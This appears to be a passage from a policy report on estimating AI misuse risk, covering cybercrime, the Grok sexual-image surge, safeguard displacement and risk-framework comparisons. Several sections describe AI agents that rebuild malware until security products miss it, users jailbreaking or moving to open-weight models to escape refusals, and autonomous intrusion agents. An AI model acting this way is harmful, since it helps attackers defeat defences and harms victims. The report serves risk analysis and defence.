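Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts experimental and recommend using the results only for rough comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to study first. They argue that publishing specific numbers still helps, because critics can point to the estimate they reject and propose another. A claim that AI "significantly" raises the risk is much harder to disprove.

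The value of the numbers depends on whether anyone checks them. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before the results of new uplift experiments come out. One of its models predicts that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. Security companies should be able to see the increase. If it doesn't appear, the researchers will have to revise the model, though it may be hard to tell whether they overestimated AI or underestimated the defenders.

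## Conditions that make a misuse scenario more or less likely

A value that fits one scenario in a risk model may be badly wrong for another, because different things hold back each kind of misuse. Seven conditions explain most of the variation:

- the number of people who want the outcome
- what they gain from it, whether money or something else
- the skill, equipment and materials they need
- AI's advantage over the tools they already have
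- their access to a capable model, including any safeguards in the way
- the response of defenders
- the chance of getting caught.

Motive, gain and fear of arrest mostly affect how many people try (N) and how often (a). The other conditions mostly affect the chance that an attempt succeeds (p). The conditions also interact. If banks block more fraudulent payments, p falls immediately, and N may fall later as criminals find fraud less profitable. When a task takes no skill and carries little risk, boredom can be a sufficient motive.

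Criminals can also make money from one crime in several ways. ShinyHunters is a collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. Anthropic reports that one suspected affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen card details, and that another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Mass killing brings no comparable income, which gives far fewer people a reason to attempt it.

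### How a criminal technique spreads

Anderson and colleagues divide the growth of a criminal technique into six stages, and Hughes and colleagues use this account in their study of cybercrime forums. AI-written spam websites, which earn money from advertising, illustrate all six stages.

1. Preconditions make the technique possible. Here they were advertising that pays for visitors and chatbots that write passable text.
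2. Barriers to entry are the skills or resources that a newcomer needs. Ready-made website templates had removed most of them before chatbots arrived.
3. Paths to scale turn an experiment into a business. One forum user suggested having a model turn directory listings, such as local doctors' details, into hundreds of pages of prose.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth. Operators still had to edit the text by hand so that search engines wouldn't mark it as low quality.
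5. Weak defence lets the technique keep growing. When Google changed its rankings, forum users asked how anyone's AI-written blog had survived.
6. Saturation sets the limit. Each page earned less as traffic fell, so operators produced more pages, which made the competition worse.

A technique can stall at any stage, which helps explain why crime may change little even when a model passes a capability test. Such tests mostly concern barriers to entry. But Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of skill did not limit most cybercrime businesses, since criminals could already buy or copy the code they needed. The harder work was administration, dealing with customers, and turning the proceeds into cash.

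Hughes and colleagues also expect new techniques to spread slowly, because criminals have no outside investors to fund them through early failures and most experiments fail before they grow. This is a good default for a one- or two-year forecast, but some techniques spread faster. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had to build its own software to link the stages of an attack. According to Anthropic, anyone can now download public frameworks that do much of the same work.

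Defences can weaken too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Learning to recognise a tool used to gain defenders time, because the attacker had to write a new one. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

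The six stages best fit crimes committed for profit. People who make sexual images of a classmate don't compete for customers, so falling returns won't stop them.

### The arithmetic of the hardest step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker must find a company running vulnerable software (a 50% chance), build an attack that works against it (2%) and get the stolen data out (50%). If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

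0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Perfect help with finding the company and removing the data would raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 2%, a fourfold increase. Perfect help with building the attack would raise it to 25%, a fiftyfold increase. In general, perfect help with a step that has probability p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p.

The hardest step matters because it has the most room for improvement. Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance, whether the step goes from 2% to 4% or from 50% to 100%. An analyst therefore needs to know which step is hardest and whether AI helps with it. In Murray and colleagues' cyber models, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, and less with the 11 other kinds of step in the MITRE catalogue. Most of those estimates came from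 simulated experts, but they fit Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was better at breaking in than at staying hidden.

Repeated attempts raise the hacker's chance of success, but even a small risk of detection on each attempt can limit the gain. If the hacker can test the attack privately, 50 independent tries at 2% each give a 64% chance that at least one works, and the overall chance of success rises to about 16%. If every try has to be made against the live network, and each failure carries a 10% chance of arrest, the chance of building a working attack before getting caught is only about 17%, however long the hacker persists, and the overall chance of success is about 4%.

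Independence between the steps is also a strong assumption. The 2% might mean that one hacker in 50 can build the attack and the rest never could. If that one hacker can also manage the other two steps unaided, the overall chance is already 2%, so even perfect help with those steps adds nothing and the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

In the Active Site laboratory trial, 55% of the volunteers without AI succeeded at growing cells, but only 6.6% completed the core workflow. If AI had enabled all of them to grow cells and changed nothing else, probably no more than about 12% would have completed the workflow.

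### Grok's image editor as a natural experiment

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and website, and a public account on the social network X that replies to users' posts. In the winter of 2025–26, people used that account to make sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale. Because the account posted the pictures publicly, outsiders could count them before and after the rules changed.

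The timeline comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Users had been able to ask Grok's public account to edit images since about April 2025. In July xAI introduced a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23–24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

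Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, included images of men and children in its count and covered slightly different dates. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone makes that estimate uncertain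 by about 20% in either direction.

Neither total is a count of crimes, because the Center included people in swimwear or underwear and neither analysis established whether the people shown had consented. Even so, the scale was new. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

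#### What set off the surge

Publicity probably did more than the new button to increase the number of images, by showing a huge audience what the tool would do. The Commissioner emphasises the button, which made editing other people's pictures easier. But the button was already there for most of the nine days before Musk's post, when the account published about 35,000 images a day. Over the next nine days, it published about 490,000 a day. A better model is an unlikely explanation for the increase, since the Commissioner's timeline lists no new one after July. The misuse began before the publicity, since the companies were already investigating sexual images on 28 December.

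Almost every condition on the list favoured misuse. Users could make a picture for free with one sentence, and the account published the result for them. Many made their requests in public under their own account names, which suggests they had little fear of punishment.

xAI's own risk assessment considered "bad actors" who might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but not a large number of ordinary users making sexual deepfakes. It rated the periodic generation of such images a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". In the basic decomposition, xAI's largest error was in N.

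#### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the public account, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The proportion of sexualised images fell too. The Commissioner cites AI Forensics, a nonprofit that found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it analysed from 25 December to 1 January. By 13–14 January the share was close to 10%. Because both the total and the share fell, the number of such images was probably at least three-quarters below its peak.

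X gave the Commissioner a less impressive figure, a decrease of about half in "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". It isn't clear which total fell by about half, and a "violation" of X's rules is not the same as a picture of someone in minimal clothing.

xAI told the Commissioner that on 8 January it had also begun blocking requests for sexualised images of identifiable people on the public account. If so, nobody can separate the effect of the block from that of the subscription requirement. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as users lost interest.

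The evidence is much weaker for images people made in private. xAI said it had extended the block to the app and website on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let users generate sexual content. xAI could not give the Commissioner a reliable count of the harmful images people had made there.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website in June. That month the Commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their newer safeguards worked. The companies rejected the recommendation to suspend the image tool but committed to the other four.

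Legal consequences have been slower than the companies' own changes. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British communications regulator opened its case on 12 January and had reached no provisional decision by mid-October. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the regulator could not investigate image generation by the standalone Grok service because British online safety law did not cover it. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in December 2026. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

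### Do safeguards prevent misuse or move it elsewhere?

A safeguard that stops someone on one service may only send them to another. The net reduction in harm depends on three quantities:

*net reduction = b × (1 − d × q)*

where b is the share of harm that the safeguard blocks on the protected service, d is the share of blocked users who move to another tool, and q is the harm they do with that tool as a fraction of what they would have done otherwise. If b is 80%, d is 50% and q is 60%, harm falls by 56%. If everyone moves and the other tool is just as good, the safeguard achieves nothing.

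Nobody has measured d for the people who used Grok to make sexual images, but the surge is evidence that it was low. Other tools for making them existed long before December 2025. If most of Grok's users had been willing to seek those tools out, a free editor on X would not have caused such a large increase. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum seller who in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude, or $75 for 90. At the bulk rate, 1.8 million pictures would have cost about $1.5 million, and probably few of Grok's users would have paid.

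Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that communities that produce child sexual abuse material retrain open-weight models, partly to escape restrictions. Safeguards on commercial services do little to stop determined offenders who have already learned to do this.

In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem of non-consensual AI sexual images on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into it by AlgorithmWatch, Marsh's organisation. Without such research, outsiders can't tell how many of Grok's former users turned to other tools.

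The forums provide some evidence on displacement in cybercrime. As commercial models' refusals became harder to get around after 2024, Hughes and colleagues saw users turn to open-weight models that run offline. Known ways around these models' safeguards keep working because the developer can't update copies on other people's computers. But users found the models slower and much less useful, and running them required powerful hardware. In the formula, d was above zero but q was well below one.

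Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when they are fairly easy to bypass, because the extra cost and effort keep small schemes from growing. They don't expect safeguards to stop motivated attackers. Their conclusion depends on the gap in quality between commercial and open-weight models, which may be much smaller for some tasks than for others. If an open-weight model is good enough for the task, strong safeguards on a better commercial model do little to prevent misuse.

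Measures that target distribution avoid much of this problem because they apply no matter which tool made the content. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they would need safeguards within weeks against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, on their services. Such measures can't stop someone from making a picture and sending it privately, but they can limit how many people see it.

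### Identity checks and limited release

Identity checks are meant to raise the chance of getting caught. xAI had relied on a weak form of them, limiting how much people could do without logging in so that it could connect misuse to an account and ban the user. The Grok surge suggests that having an account is a poor deterrent when users don't expect anyone to act against them. The later subscription requirement may have worked better, because payment details are harder to invent and many people won't pay for a joke. But it may have coincided with the new block on requests, so it is unclear how much the requirement contributed.

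Criminals can also use someone else's identity. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help in evading bans. Since January 2026, forum users have also talked more about running many phones to get round companies' per-device limits. In the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which checking the identity of the key's owner would not have stopped.

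These workarounds still cost money, and some buyers pay for access they never receive. Fake offers of Claude access became noticeably more common on the forums in 2026. Like refusals, identity checks probably discourage casual users much more than organised groups.

For some crimes it makes more sense to check identities at a later step. A fraudster can make a fake video with many tools but has far fewer ways to show it to millions of people. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-made content to impersonate public figures and promote investments. The Commission wants Meta to establish who is behind its adverts, for example by verifying advertisers, and to exchange warnings with banks. The findings are preliminary,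 Meta has yet to respond in full, and fraudsters might hire or steal verified accounts.

Limited release of the strongest models is even harder to evaluate. Claude Fable and Mythos are almost absent from Anthropic's published misuse cases, but safeguards are only one possible reason, and attackers achieved a great deal with older models. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Keeping the best model from criminals reduces harm only if they need it for something a weaker model can't do, and only until an open-weight model can do the same.

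### Five scenarios compared

The table applies the conditions to the five most discussed kinds of misuse.

| Scenario | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that hold it back | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Many people want them, and making them takes little skill or money. Few users seem to fear punishment. | Safeguards on large services, and removal by platforms | Public counts, regulators' findings and surveys of victims |
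| Fraud | Large profits and many existing offenders. AI makes it cheaper to contact victims. | Banks' checks, wary victims and the difficulty of cashing out | Complaints, forum studies and regulators' findings |
| Influence campaigns | States and companies pay for them, and text costs almost nothing. | Difficulty in finding an audience | Developers' records, which outsiders can partly check |
| Network intrusion | Money and espionage are strong motives, and agents can do most of the technical work. | Well-defended networks, the risk of arrest and the need to sell or use what is stolen | Capability tests, developers' cases and attackers' own files |
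| Biological weapons | Models give increasingly useful advice. | Few people want the outcome, and it takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. | Experiments with people and expert forecasts, with almost no observed use |

Sexual images come closest to meeting every condition and have the most direct evidence. Another surge on the scale of January 2026 probably depends more on whether a large platform again offers a free image editor with weak safeguards than on progress in image models.

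In fraud and propaganda, AI mostly helps with work that was already fairly easy, such as writing messages and articles. It helps less with getting money past a bank or attracting readers. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of attempts more than the chance that each one succeeds. Fraud can still grow considerably as attempts increase, but propaganda gains less from volume if nobody reads it.

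Network intrusion has changed most since 2025, because AI now helps with steps that used to require an expert. Anthropic describes an attacker who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers are still held back partly by their own mistakes, which help investigators. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and several access credentials.

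A lone beginner trying to make a biological weapon faces several obstacles, and better advice from a model removes only one of them. A state programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, and its scientists have little reason to fear arrest at home. AI would add less to its basic abilities but might speed up its research.

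## Realistic estimates and worst cases compared

A worst-case assessment describes what attackers could achieve if everything went their way. A realistic estimate predicts how often they will succeed, given their actual skills and access and the opposition they face. The worst case for a lone beginner who wants a biological weapon may be an epidemic, even though nearly every such attempt may fail in the laboratory. Governments can use worst cases to decide which events to guard against and realistic estimates to decide how much to spend on each, but people often use one as if it were the other.

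### How a worst case turns into an estimate

The usual cause is a series of small, cautious choices. In the invented example below, an analyst estimates what AI-assisted attacks on hospitals will cost in a year, then doubles every factor to be safe.

| Factor | Best guess | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack hospitals | 50 | 100 |
| Share of them with a capable AI agent | 40% | 80% |
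| Hospitals each group attacks in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $4 million | $128 million |

None of the cautious values looks absurd, but caution pushes every error in the same direction, so five doublings multiply the result by 32 (2⁵). Honest mistakes distort the result less because they partly cancel. If each factor were independently and equally likely to be twice or half its true value, the result would be off by a factor of two about 63% of the time and 32 times too high about 3% of the time.

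Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a real calculation with the same structure, for a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. The blogger thezvi gives the figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company puts the chance that any one threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. It considers a total of 1 in 50 per decade (0.2% a year) to be at the high end, and the lowest total thezvi mentions is 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the tops of the three ranges, and separately the bottoms, gives those totals if there are about ten threat actors.

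The two totals differ 400-fold, although no single factor varies more than tenfold. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1 in 600 per decade. The high-end figure of 2% a decade is 12 times that. Anthropic labels it as high, but anyone who repeats it without the label is presenting a high-end figure as a realistic estimate.

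People can also quote test results without mentioning the test conditions. For example, someone might cite GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network without adding that the model's safeguards were off and no security team was watching.

### How an estimate comes out too low

Multiplying unlikely steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that a catastrophe from a new weapon would need several individually unlikely events and that "collectively the whole sequence is highly unlikely". The August report repeats this argument, but thezvi distrusts it because it has only three steps, there is evidence that states already run secret weapons programmes, and dangerous material has escaped by accident before. These objections are mostly about how likely each step is.

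Leaving out a route to harm is a more serious error, because analyzing the other routes carefully cannot correct it. The February report listed ways someone might get prolonged help from Claude with a known chemical or biological weapon, including finding or buying a jailbreak, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, and stealing the model. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

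The list omitted the contractors who rate Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these people used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even less sophisticated threat actors. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations and staff read the most suspicious ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

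Suppose an analyst lists six routes and gives each a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster in a year, for a total of 0.6%. If a forgotten seventh route has a 2% chance, the true total is 2.6%, and more precise figures for the first six would hardly have improved the estimate. An analyst should therefore add an allowance for unlisted routes, even though its size is a guess, because leaving it out treats their risk as zero.

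The same incident shows how an estimate can go wrong by treating linked factors as independent. A single setting, meant only for internal use, turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. If two protections each fail 5% of the time, both fail once in 400 times when the failures are independent, but once in 20 when they always share a cause. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

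A third error is to ignore improvements in the models. If the number of successful attacks doubles every six months, a forecast that assumes today's rate will underestimate the total by a factor of about 2.2 over one year and 5.4 over two. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but assuming no growth also needs a justification.

### Past warnings and what happened

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI-made content and the number of elections due. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published that December, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and judged that the deceptive ones would have been easy to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the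 misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Fact-checkers can miss a good fake, so the true share may have been higher, but it would have to be many times higher to support the warnings.

The US midterms of November 2026 are a harder test because tools for cloning voices and making video improved a great deal in two years. It is too early to reach a verdict a month after the vote. Reaching one would require the same kind of count, including how many of the fakes had an audience and how many needed AI.

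Researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Many people feared that attackers with similar help would exploit the flaws faster than administrators could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. The fear about speed was partly right, because *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October 2026, four days before the patches.

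The feared mass break-ins did not happen that month. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). A day later, operators of a network of hijacked devices had joined the attacks, still without a confirmed success (Kovacs (2026), *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums up the position soon afterwards. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and attacked targets in four countries.

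The warning's accuracy is hard to judge because the warning changed what people did. Administrators patched their servers and Japanese banks went offline, which removed many of the targets. But Arghire also notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so patching probably can't explain the whole result. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws must have mattered too. The warning seems to have overstated the number of break-ins but correctly predicted that some would happen.

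**AI-run intrusions.** The forecasts were too low. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Six months later Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the model needed people only at a few key moments. By August 2026 Cisco's researchers had described a system that broke into a series of real targets and secured lasting access without human involvement. Someone could still argue that those attacks weren't "advanced", but the judgement that skilled people would have to stay involved now looks wrong, since a novice has breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to commercial agents.

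The use of AI in hacking has also spread beyond a few prominent cases. Cisco Talos describes a Chinese-speaking group, UAT-10147, that attacks web servers around the world, including those of governments, schools and media companies. The group relies on publicly known flaws and uses AI at most stages, from reconnaissance and writing attack code to maintaining access. Its attacks resemble ordinary, high-volume intrusion more than the elaborate campaign of November 2025.

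Sexual images made with Grok are a second case of underestimated risk. xAI rated the risk "low", but within months Grok produced well over a million such images in nine days.

Four cases are too few to establish a track record, and they are ones people remember. Still, the errors have plausible causes. The warnings that overstated the risk assumed that later steps would be easy, such as finding an audience for a fake or getting an attack to work on ordinary servers. The assessments that were too low underestimated how fast agents would improve or how many ordinary people would misuse a free tool.

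### What a period without events proves

People often argue that if a danger were real, it would have happened by now. The strength of this argument depends on how often the event was expected to happen and how long people have been watching for it.

If events occur independently at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is, by the usual 95% standard, the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

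*upper bound on r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T*

Three years without such an attack give an upper bound of about one attack a year, which excludes very little. Lowering the bound to Anthropic's high-end figure of 0.2% a year would take 1,500 years without such an attack.

Three years without an AI-assisted catastrophe are strong evidence against dramatic claims. If a prediction of four a year were right, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 1 in 160,000. The record can also help distinguish moderate estimates from extreme ones, since three years without an event are about 2.9 times as likely if the annual chance is 0.3% as they are if it is 30%. But, as with the expert forecasts of an epidemic, a few years without an event can't distinguish 0.3% from 1.5%.

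Assuming a constant rate makes the upper bound too low, because models were weaker in the early years. If the rate instead doubles every year, the three years without an event are equivalent to less than two years of exposure at the latest rate. The upper bound then rises to 1.7 events for the latest year and is 3.4 for the coming year.

In principle, a count of failed attempts is far more informative than a count of years without an incident. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 3/n. On 22 October, that rule would have put the chance that an attack on the PHP flaws succeeds at no more than about three in a million. Reports of 24 compromised firewalls appeared six days later. The rule failed because the attempts weren't independent. Thousands of them may have used the same faulty code, and their failure was no evidence of how a better-prepared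 group would do against different targets. Officials can also count only the successes they find, and a skilled intruder may stay hidden for months.

### The argument over planning for the worst

Worst-case planning is most justified where a harm would be vast, irreversible and hard to foresee. In most areas, people improve safety after something goes wrong. Banks improve their checks after a fraud, and software companies patch a flaw after an attack. Anthropic argues that this doesn't work for biological weapons, because an attack may come without early warning signs and robust defences are difficult to build. Waiting for evidence of harm could therefore mean waiting until an attack has happened.

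Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A developer can relax a filter that is too strict, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, because skilled actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The Next Web reports that the company also loosened biology safeguards on a public model this year. Starting strict and relaxing later delays some research, which is less serious than the deaths that could result from doing the opposite.

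Uncertainty about risk can be a reason for caution. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed safety assessments may create "a false sense of security". They dispute the belief that a lack of hands-on skill will stop most attackers, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for a bomb. His case is weak evidence about how many people could do the same, but planners who fear a single catastrophic success have to account for exceptional people.

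People can oppose this approach and still believe that catastrophe is possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should favour resilience, measures that help under many possible futures, over drastic steps aimed at one speculative scenario. They also think the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider that sees thousands of copies can. Elsewhere they have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events and no tested theory from which to derive them.

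Hughes and colleagues, who studied the cybercrime forums, also object on political grounds. They argue that scenarios in which AI seizes control of infrastructure are shaping regulation, although the harm they observed is far more ordinary. They think alarming stories attract investment by making the technology look powerful, and encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They consider AI-assisted harassment, especially of women and vulnerable communities, more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. Much of this harassment depends on mainstream platforms, so they want regulation of those companies' business models as well as better safeguards.

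The Grok surge supports them, since nobody needed a theory about future models to foresee it. Worst-case planning also has drawbacks that its supporters admit. Anthropic says that extending its filters to every use that might help someone develop a new weapon could seriously hold back beneficial life sciences research. It isn't sure that any way of making that risk very low would be worth the harm to society.

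However, the claim that one concern draws effort from the other needs evidence in each case. Anthropic's biology filters did not stop xAI from blocking sexual images. The objection is more convincing for legislators' time and research funding, which are limited, though some measures, such as monitoring accounts and reporting incidents, serve both purposes. Findings from open forums are also a poor guide to what a state or a fanatic would attempt.

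Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use both approaches, combining firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. AI developers can't simply copy this, because they train their models on data and don't fully understand how the models work inside, whereas an engineer can often calculate from a component's design whether it will withstand a given load. For now, a guarantee that a model will never help with a weapon is itself a probability estimate, based on how often testers have got past the model's safeguards.

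### Comparing a rare catastrophe with a common harm

Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by its cost, seems to offer a way to compare the two kinds of danger. GovAI's bioterrorism study equates the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in its model to about $100 billion. Losses reported in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 came to $893 million. The epidemic's expected annual loss is therefore more than 100 times the losses in the complaints, although the epidemic has only about a 1% chance of happening in any year.

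The ranking is much less secure than that ratio suggests, because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. COVID-19 cost an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, according to research that Anthropic quotes. If a new weapon did only that much damage, Anthropic's high-end probability would imply an expected loss of about $28 billion a year, and the lowest figure, 1 in 20,000 per decade, would imply about $69 million. The FBI's total lies between them. At ten times the damage of COVID-19, the minimum Anthropic expects, the range would be $690 million to $280 billion, which still includes the FBI's total.

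It also depends on the dollar value assigned to each harm. GovAI's figures imply about $8 million per death, which is in line with what US agencies use but is still a choice. The FBI's figures count only money that victims in one country reported losing, and they include losses that would have occurred without AI. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl usually adds nothing to those figures, so any ranking by financial loss will put sexual images near the bottom, however much they harm the people in them.

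Another difficulty is that expected loss is an average, which is less useful for rare catastrophes than for frequent losses. An insurer can cover thousands of frauds because next year's losses will probably resemble this year's. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion, even though a country can absorb a $1 billion loss every year and might never fully recover from losing $1 trillion. This is a good reason to give catastrophes extra weight. How much extra depends on values, and raising the probability estimate is the wrong way to add it, because that presents a value judgement as a fact.

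Finally, the best use of money depends on how much loss it would prevent, not just on the size of the problem. Suppose a $10 million programme would cut the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures by 5%, saving about $45 million. To save as much, $10 million spent on biosecurity would have to cut the expected loss by 0.16% if that loss is $28 billion, but by 65% if it is $69 million. A planner who can't narrow this range may do better to look for measures that are cheap or useful in both cases, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA or faster detection of outbreaks.

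### What official rules and company frameworks require

Most rules for AI developers define severity in numbers and likelihood in words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to treating the two alike. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls for risk modelling. Its safety chapter requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk, including misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. But developers may express the result as a percentage range, a score or a phrase such as "unlikely", and the code defines unacceptable levels of risk mainly by what the model can do, so a company can comply without publishing a number.

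NIST, the US federal standards agency, defines risk in its general AI framework as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. In its draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST asks developers to describe likely threat actors and measure how much a model would help them compared with the tools they already have. This resembles a realistic estimate, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't require a numerical probability.

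California's law on frontier AI is stricter about severity, defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes "material". Anthropic (2026) recommends a similar definition in the framework for AI regulation it published in June. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "plausible", and the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels describe abilities, with no estimate of how often anyone will use them.

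Anthropic's risk reports look beyond capability thresholds to actors, safeguards and ways around those safeguards. They also separate the risk the company adds from the risk if every developer behaved as it does. In February the final ratings were all verbal. The risk from new chemical or biological weapons, for example, was rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". One of the inputs was numerical. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a widely known and highly effective jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none in at least the six months before the report.

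The August report is the clearest case of a developer putting a probability on a catastrophe from misuse. Its high-end estimate is a 0.2% chance a year, or 1 in 50 per decade, of something much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the company summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible. A reader might not guess from the word "low" that the upper estimate was this high.

Ratings can also stay the same because a definition has changed. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that the company thinks its models may already provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. In a later system card, Anthropic says it holds its judgement on new weapons "with some uncertainty". There are defensible reasons to focus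 on scarce expertise, but readers comparing the reports need to know that the threshold changed.

Outside reviewers can catch a rating that the evidence doesn't support. METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was "very low" and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, citing a lack of rigour in the analysis. That section concerned AI's possible effect on the pace of science, not misuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have ordered an external review of the August report, but The Next Web reports that it did not.

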